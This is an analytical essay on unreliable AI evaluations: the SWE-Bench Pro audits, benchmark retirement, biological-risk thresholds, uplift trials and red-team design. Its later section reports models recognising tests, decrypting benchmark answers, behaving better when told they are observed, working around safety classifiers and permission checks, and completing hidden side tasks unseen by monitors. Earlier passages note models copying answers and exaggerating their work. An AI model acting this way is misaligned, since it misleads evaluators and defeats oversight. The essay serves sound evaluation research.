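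*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement, audited 100 random Pro tasks with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, users had to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests came from a version of the software that still had a bug, so a correct solution would fail. Requirements often went far beyond what the tests checked. The post recommended against switching to Pro. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, reported this to the project and got no reply.

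A small random check would have been enough to reveal the problem. The lower of OpenAI's later estimates was that 27% of Pro's tasks were broken. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would contain no broken tasks only about once in 600 tries, and a sample of 100 would have given the share of broken tasks to within about nine percentage points. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a broken task, which OpenAI had just trained people to do.

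Other organisations moved to Pro too, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, which switched its public dashboard from Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains how its staff validated their setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That was a sensible check of the setup, but it could not show whether the tasks themselves were sound, because a broken task gives the same wrong result to everyone who runs it correctly.

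### The retraction

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter looked at the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task.

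| | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI rounded this to about 30%. The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Both reviews also covered only flagged tasks. A random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

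It may have missed tests that were too easy to pass, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task that every model passes with half-finished work leaves no such record. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The LessWrong audit had also found weak tests to be common.

By OpenAI's counts, Pro had a larger known share of broken tasks than the test it replaced. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose the tasks differently in the two audits.

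The best score on Pro had also reached 80.3%. If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones gets 65.9%, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks, so they probably can't explain all of those passes. The others could come from memorised solutions, lucky guesses or cheating. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its index of coding agents because some models copied the answer from a project's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

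Scale doesn't seem to have replied publicly. In October, it still described the test as rigorous and realistic on its page for Pro and did not mention OpenAI's findings there.

### OpenAI's conflict of interest

OpenAI was judging tests on which its own models competed. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction coincided with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article reposted on a Chinese news site, accused OpenAI of a double standard for rejecting Pro just after being overtaken by a rival model, Grok 4.5.

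OpenAI had something to gain from Pro being dropped. In Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook one of Anthropic's agents.

But the faults were real. The LessWrong audit had described them more than four months earlier, and Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro for its own reasons before OpenAI's retraction. OpenAI also had to admit that its recommendation had been wrong. A bad ranking could still have made the company look harder, or sooner, than it otherwise would have. A developer with a stake in the result can find real faults, but it may be less eager to look for them in a test that its models are leading.

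Publishing the verdict on each task would let outsiders check for this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published no such verdicts after either of its 2026 audits, although it had released its reviewers' ratings in 2024. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail covering the faults found, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test.

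### Broken trends and misplaced thresholds

Switching tests twice also made it harder to see how fast models were improving. Pro's best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but changes in the setup could account for about 18 of those 57 points. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with a cost limit and a maximum of 50 turns, while Scale Labs gives it a score of 41.8% with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Memorisation or weak tests could also account for some of the rise.

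Dropping an old measure too early is a particular problem for a safety rule that refers to a score. Suppose a company has promised extra security for any model that solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 would have qualified, but it scores 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so it would no longer qualify if the company simply replaced "Verified" with "Pro" in its policy. If the company stops running Verified without changing the policy, the rule will never apply to another model. OpenAI used SWE-bench as only one of several evaluations, so one bad test would have done less damage to its process. A conversion formula from a bridging study could help the company choose a new threshold, but not if a third of the new test is broken.

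The kind of fault also matters, because tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked answers and weak tests make it look more capable. A company buying a coding assistant should worry more about overestimates, but someone using the same test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release should worry more about underestimates. OpenAI's original complaint about SWE-bench in 2024 was that it underestimated what models could do on their own. SWE-bench Pro had both kinds of fault, so it is hard to know whether a particular model's score is too high or too low.

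Dropping Pro also left developers without an agreed replacement. In July, OpenAI called for new tests written by experienced software developers but didn't name a replacement. Other coding tests existed, but none had the standing Verified once had. Ganhotra notes that companies were already filling launch announcements with private tests. In April, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a test whose contents it didn't disclose.

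By autumn, public successors were coming into wider use. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured Terminal-Bench 4.0. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a test, released on 27 October, with stricter grading based on whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's work. Anthropic used the test on 9 November to compare Claude Fable 5.2 with competitors (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and OpenAI cited it eight days later (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

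Two weeks is very little time for outsiders to find faults in FrontierCode 2.0, though the benchmark had earlier versions. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in how such tests turn out.

### A procedure for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues' 2025 framework for deprecating benchmarks would have prevented some of this. Besides saturation, contamination, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter, they list three grounds for retiring a test: its items are so unbalanced that a model can do well by always giving the most common answer, it rests on assumptions that no longer hold, or the meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

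They deliberately set no numerical limits, and compare the list to case law, which develops through precedent.

The procedure has three phases. First, the benchmark's makers or an outside body assess which parts are still valid, and anyone affected can appeal. The assessors then publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, and guidance on past results and alternatives. Finally, they notify users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared, much as journals mark retracted papers. Researchers and legal investigators can still access the old test.

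OpenAI's two decisions followed this only in part:

| Step | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Audit of 138 hard tasks and a contamination check | Audit of 286 flagged tasks |
| Extent | Full, for the most advanced models | Unclear; OpenAI retracted its recommendation and advised care with results |
| Transition period | None | None |
| Past results | General warning, no corrected scores | General warning, no corrected scores |
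| Alternative | Pro | None |
| Notice in the original place | None on OpenAI's 2024 launch page as of June | None on Scale's page as of October |
| Appeal | None | None |

The missing notices could easily mislead people. In December 2026, the top of OpenAI's February article still recommended Pro, five months after the company had changed its mind.

Under the framework, Verified was a good candidate for full deprecation because models had memorised an unknown number of its tasks. Anyone with the list of 82 faulty tasks could remove them, but that would still leave memorised tasks among the other 418.

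Pro looks more suitable for partial deprecation. Removing the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected would leave 482, nearly as many as Verified had. Scale could release those as a new numbered version and recalculate old scores from the models' recorded results. Deleting the later project history, as Epoch AI already does when it runs Verified, would stop models from copying answers from it. Memorisation would still be a concern, because by April OpenAI was attaching a warning about it to its own Pro score. But none of this can happen without the list of broken tasks, which OpenAI hasn't published.

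The framework calls for an alternative but does not require anyone to audit it first. One of San Joaquin and colleagues' fictional notices retires part of the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead, taking effect in November 2025 after a six-month transition. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months later, so users who followed the notice would have moved to another failing test.

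### The cost of waiting

There's a serious argument for acting as quickly as OpenAI did in February. A misleading test does harm for as long as people rely on it, so a long search for a perfect successor could easily do more damage than an imperfect switch. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without knowing that it may have memorised some of the answers. In safety work, a false score can lead to a bad release decision or cause researchers to work on the wrong problem.

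How long is it worth waiting? Suppose that relying on a faulty test does the same harm each month, whether the test is old or new. Checking the new test takes *m* months. If nobody checks it, people take *T* months to discover that it's faulty, and the chance that it is faulty is *q*. Checking first costs *m* extra months of harm if the new test is sound, and saves *T* − *m* months if it isn't. It is therefore worthwhile when:

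(1 − q)m < q(T − m), which simplifies to m < qT

For Pro, *T* was about four and a half months. If OpenAI had thought there was an even chance of serious faults, a check lasting up to about two months would have been worth the delay. The LessWrong post took about a day. A proper review of 100 random tasks by several engineers would take longer, but probably weeks rather than months.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has to rely on one test or the other. OpenAI could have abandoned Verified in February without recommending Pro, which is roughly the position it reached in July. Its evidence against Verified was strong enough to justify stopping at once, but its evidence for Pro was much weaker, and it could have called Pro a promising test whose grading it hadn't yet checked.

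### Withdrawal, overlap or a minimum check

Withdrawing a test immediately is right when its errors understate the danger and people are acting on the results. Suppose a test of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon marks many correct answers wrong, so every model looks safer than it is. The developer should stop citing the test as evidence of safety that day, even if it has no replacement. Until it has checked a new test, the developer can treat the ability as unmeasured and keep the safeguards it would use for a capable model.

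For a test that is merely worn out, a period of overlap is usually better. The developer runs both tests and bases no important decision on the new one alone until someone independent has audited a random sample of its tasks. Cognition published scores on the old and new versions of FrontierCode for the same models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
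| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The six models' scores span 7.6 points on the old version and 21.6 on the new one, so the new version separates them much better. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of the six to last, which makes it less likely that the company designed the new version to favor its own model. Neither fact is visible from the 2.0 scores alone. The table can't show whether the new tasks are sound, because broken tasks could also spread the scores out.

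Running the old and new tests together lets sales staff keep quoting the more flattering number. A fixed end date helps, and the six months in San Joaquin and colleagues' fictional notice seems reasonable for a test that has become less informative through normal use, but it would be too long for one whose results obscure a danger.

The third policy is to keep the old test only as a minimum check, so that a bad result counts against a model but a good one doesn't count in its favour. This policy needs no new threshold, and it suits saturated tests on which a high score is supposed to indicate safety, since a drop from earlier models' scores is still a warning.

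It works less well for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is the reassuring result. Broken tasks alone can produce a low score, so a low score on Verified shouldn't reassure a developer. A surprisingly high score might still be worth investigating, even if memorisation turns out to explain it.

Old tests kept for this purpose need a clear label. Epoch AI still runs 484 of Verified's tasks but marks the benchmark "Flawed". When it upgraded its testing software in February 2026, it gave the results a new version number and retested important models, and their scores rose significantly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction, separating the evaluations used to assess whether a model had reached a risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". Developers could report a demoted test in the second group, where it would not affect the decision.

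## What do developers rely on when the tests behind release decisions stop working?

When a test stops working, the problem is bigger if it was a developer's main reason for believing that a model wasn't dangerous than if it was a coding benchmark, which the developer can keep as background information without much harm. Several of Anthropic's tests of this kind had stopped working by 2026, and its release decisions came to depend more on expert ratings and on what its staff noticed while using the models.

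### Capability thresholds and rule-out tests

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. A framework sets capability thresholds for harmful things a model might be able to do or help someone do. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic defines them in its September 2026 system card, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

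Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so developers use rule-out tests, which are tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may still be below it, because the task is much easier than making a weapon.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a threshold. A model above the threshold would pass the rule-out test 95% of the time, and a model below it would pass 20% of the time. A fail lowers the chance that the new model is above the threshold to 1.5%, and a pass raises it to 54%. A few generations later, models below the threshold also pass 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails, even though the questions and the grading haven't changed.

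Some of Anthropic's biology tests have nearly stopped working. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions with images, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the experts' average of 0.221. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer virology tasks, the threshold is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

METR had the same trouble with software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. It couldn't set one without more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research.

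### Assuming the worst, or changing the threshold

A developer that can't rule out a capability can assume the model has it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, releasing it under stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for biological weapons. It now treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. The safeguards include classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and controls on who can get an exemption.

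This is a good answer when the safeguards' drawbacks are acceptable, because the developer's decision no longer depends on a test that has stopped working. Those drawbacks fall partly on legitimate users. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable may block some ordinary research by a biologist who doesn't have access to Mythos.

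Assuming that a model has crossed a threshold is less attractive at higher thresholds, where the required safeguards may be much more expensive. Anthropic has taken a middle course on CB-2. It judged that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were below the threshold but still gave them wider biology safeguards than its weaker models.

The thresholds have also changed. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research.

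Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, objected to the change in wording for new weapons in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The wording used to cover models that significantly help people who want to develop such weapons, but now covers only models that can replace scarce experts, which is a strictly harder condition to meet. Mowshowitz doubts the premise that expertise is the only bottleneck that matters.

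The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it is harder to test models against. A benchmark can show that a model answers virology questions better than experts do, but developers have to judge whether it could replace one of the world's best virologists on a long project.

### Which tests Anthropic dropped and added

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests in judging whether AI can automate AI research. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic once used automated research tasks as evidence, but recent models beat the best human scores on many of them, and Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1.

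The most important evidence for Mythos 5.1 came instead from Anthropic's staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work before its release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

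For the acceleration condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. It found none, but it redacted many of the measures behind that conclusion from its public risk report. It wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had saturated and there were early signs of acceleration.

OpenAI lost a test in a similar way when it abandoned SWE-bench, once one of its measures of model autonomy. Anthropic's changes cover more areas:

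| Area | Test dropped or due to be dropped | Test changed or added | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | A test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, due to be dropped | VCT, updated for newer models | Anthropic assumes the model has the capability |
| New weapons (CB-2) | None | New scores for an RNA design task | Experts' ratings and observed weaknesses |
| Automated AI research | Automated research tasks | None in the same role | Staff experience and internal measures of speed |
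| Alignment | None | Longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents | Automated audit, monitoring and study of the model's internals |

The alignment tests in the last row were new with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

METR's outside evaluations have changed too. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, three weeks later, METR had 10 business days of access and tested the model on five tasks. It said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

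Anthropic described the outside findings on Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. That is fair, but the agreement is weaker support than a reader might assume, because an assessment that uses Anthropic's measurements may well repeat any errors in them that METR can't see.

### How experts judge the biology risk

Anthropic still runs automated biology tests, and recent changes to them show some of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version of VCT, 0.59 to 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test's software, Mythos 5 scored higher, 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for CB-1, which seems right, but the update would have reversed the ranking for anyone using VCT to compare the two models.

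The DNA-screening test has a different fault. Anthropic found that its grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of 10 pathogens, well short of the level that Anthropic would consider even a low concern, but that result isn't reassuring when the grader is unreliable. Anthropic therefore plans to stop using the test.

The RNA task looks stronger. Anthropic developed it with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The data are unpublished, so contamination is unlikely. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of those people, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers. When the original scores no longer separated recent models well, Anthropic added two new scores but kept the old ones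 for comparing models with people.

Even so, Anthropic calls the task a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. A model that has passed it could be on either side of the CB-2 threshold, and Anthropic relies heavily on people to decide which side it is on.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

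A separate exercise tested whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

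That result could easily support a more worrying conclusion than the one Anthropic reached. Anthropic based its CB-2 decision on weaknesses that testers kept finding. The model rarely had original ideas, gave overoptimistic plans until challenged, and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Testers mostly used an earlier version without the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects these faults are worse in that version, and wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence.

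A decision based on a model's weaknesses is sound only until someone overcomes them. Anthropic reports that better prompting and tools already help somewhat, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was still below CB-2. But he expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' usual failures, suddenly changing what people can do with them, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

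The results that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card make the warning hard to dismiss. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could cite the feasibility scores, while a critic could cite the time saved. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have triggered the threshold.

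### A controlled trial with novices

Expert ratings are opinions about how much a model would help someone, but a controlled trial can measure the help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial to date in a physical laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

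The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

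| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the cell-growing result was close (P = 0.059). People with language models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps in four of the tasks, and the group with language models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

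The main result is too uncertain to show whether AI helps. The estimated ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

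The uncertainty was large because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had.

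The trial still provides evidence that question sets can't, because much of the skill it tested was manual or visual, or lay in knowing what to ask. The models did well on biology benchmarks, but both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

### Why the trial can't settle the matter for later models

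Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials in the assembly task. A later model that got them right could remove an obstacle that stopped most participants, and the success rate might jump instead of rising gradually. People may also have become better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone adds specialised tools.

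The trial also addresses only part of the question. Its participants already had materials and a working laboratory, so it didn't test how hard these would be for a real attacker to obtain, or how a model might help. And because the participants were novices, the trial is relevant to CB-1, while the threshold Anthropic is still trying to rule out concerns the best experts.

Repeating the trial for every model is impractical. An eight-week trial that started when Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 would have ended in mid-September, after the release of Mythos 5.1 and a few days before the release of Opus 5.5. Anthropic sometimes skips trials with people for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

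An occasional trial could still be useful for checking the quicker tests. If researchers evaluated the same model with novices, expert red-teamers and an automated test, they could see whether the red-teamers' and automated results had predicted how much the novices gained. Enough of these comparisons would give a developer some grounds for relying on the quicker tests between trials.

### What makes two red-team results comparable

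Expert red-teaming is faster than a trial, but its results depend heavily on how testers do it. For example, a system can seem safer than another because testers spent less time on it. Suppose they spend 20 hours trying to make system A give dangerous help and 200 hours on system B, and each hour has a 2% chance of finding a failure in A and a 0.5% chance in B. They will find no failures in A 67% of the time and none in B only 37% of the time, even though each hour of testing is four times as likely to find a failure in A.

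A protocol therefore has to fix the testers' time, and also their access, before anyone can compare two results. Someone who can see the model's reasoning, turn off its safeguards or use it with research tools will usually find more than someone with an ordinary account. Anthropic's biology testers generally had a version without safety training, along with web search and research tools. Their results are evidence of what the model can do if its safeguards fail, but provide little evidence of how often that would happen.

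The testers' skill matters just as much. Anthropic noticed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors, while others carried them forward. If generalists tested one model and specialists tested the next, the change in testers could therefore look like a change in the model. Mythos 5.2 saved an estimated 15 days of work, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but its estimate would also rise if its teams were more skilled or had a different problem to solve.

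A report of "three failures" would also be meaningless without a definition of failure. One team might count any answer that a textbook wouldn't contain, while another might count only a complete plan that would work. On Anthropic's scales, the same scenario can correctly get a high rating for the help the model gave and a low one for feasibility.

Finally, the protocol has to specify who grades the results and how to handle disagreement. The three chemistry ratings described above, 3, 3 and 0, have a median of 3 and an average of 2. If the panel had included two people who agreed with the harshest expert, the median would have been 0. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the individual ratings, because an average alone would have hidden how much the experts disagreed.

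Government AI institutes could measure how repeatable a protocol is by each running it on the same version of a model, with their own testers, before comparing results. If two institutes' results for one model differ as much as one institute's results for two models, the protocol isn't reliable enough to rank the two models. Repeating the tests would take expert time that could go to finding new problems, so it makes most sense for protocols that release decisions depend on.

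### Fixed attacks and adaptive testing

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing every system with the same list of attacks, and anyone with the list can repeat the test. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed against an old model and 20 against its successor, the successor is better at resisting those attacks, and the difference can't be due to the testers' skill.

Real attackers can try something else when an attack fails. A developer may also have trained its model on attacks similar to those in the test. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody can break the system.

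Adaptive testing, such as red-teaming, is closer to the real situation. One confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists. Finding no failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the testers may not have tried hard enough. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success only about 63% of the time.

Adaptive results are also harder to compare, since each system faces different attacks. Reporting the number of attempts or hours before the first failure helps, as long as the testers have similar skill and don't apply what they learned on one system to the next. Developers should give adaptive testing more weight in release decisions, because they need to know what a determined person could do. The fixed list is better for checking whether an update has made the model worse. If adaptive testers find a new weakness,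 the developer can add it to the list.

### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests depend on a model behaving much the same way whether or not it is being tested. That has become harder to assume. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a public test of web research and decrypted its answers. Recognizing the test made the model look more capable in those cases. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that recognized it was being tested might deliberately do badly and look safer than it is.

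One way to detect evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this can miss a lot. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved on this measure over its predecessor, but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

Developers now also examine models' internal activity. For recent models, an investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator found signs of awareness and could connect them to a particular choice the model made. The share of transcripts at that level has risen:

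| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures appear in cheema's (2026) critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which argues that Anthropic hasn't estimated how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look better or worse. The size of that effect matters more than how often a model recognizes tests. Results are still useful if a model recognizes every test but acts the same way regardless, but they could be badly misleading if it recognizes only a tenth of the tests and hides serious misbehaviour in those.

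A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut they weren't supposed to take. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, without the sentence | Took the shortcut, with the sentence |
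|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the sentence, and 7.6 times as often with it. So a test that models easily recognize could greatly exaggerate the improvement from one version to the next. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Real tests are also rarely so easy to recognize.

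A new test may avoid contamination for a while, but models can still recognize it as a test if the situation looks artificial, even if they have never seen the questions. Comparing an old test with a new one can also be misleading if models recognize one more easily than the other, because a difference in realism will then look like a difference in safety.

More realistic scenarios help, and OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations goes further. A developer can also add and remove signs of testing, as peralice did, and report how the model's behaviour changes. Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the artificial setting. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses.

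But monitoring can only catch misbehaviour that the monitors can identify. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the company's most capable models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In its August risk report, the company says one limitation of its case for safety is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

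### How much judgment outsiders can check

Human judgment has advantages. Someone who has used a model for weeks may notice that it exaggerates its results, even if nobody thought to write a test for that. Experts can try a new approach as soon as a model improves, but a new benchmark takes months to build. If Anthropic had kept using its saturated research tasks, it would have had precise numbers that were no longer relevant to the release decision.

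But outsiders can't rerun a month of experience inside Anthropic the way they can rerun a published benchmark. Anthropic chose not to quote specific examples of Mythos 5.1's failures in research, so readers have to accept its description. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Surveys have faults too, but a company can at least publish the question and count the answers.

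The people making the judgment also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they can misjudge it even if they are honest. Staff may not notice how much the models have improved in total if each one seemed only slightly better than the last. They also learn more about what the model does for cooperative colleagues than about what it could do for an attacker.

The dispute over AI research shows how much can depend on judgment. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, which is a sustained speedup by a factor of 2. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the two measures are comparable, the estimate is too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic was right. In a separate assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR thought it unlikely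 that the model could fully automate AI research, but wrote that it was uncertain.

METR's estimate drew on far more internal information than its usual pre-release tests, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside companies. Reading a company's own account is easier but provides a weaker check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment using only the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers could test whether the argument held together, but were much less likely to find anything Anthropic had left out.

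Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's method as gathering data and then going by "vibes", but thinks it usually leads to good decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, written in February, Mowshowitz had likewise supported a release while warning that the process behind it was breaking down. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a company can be right about several models in a row when all of them are well below a threshold, and that record is little evidence of how well it will judge a model close to the threshold.

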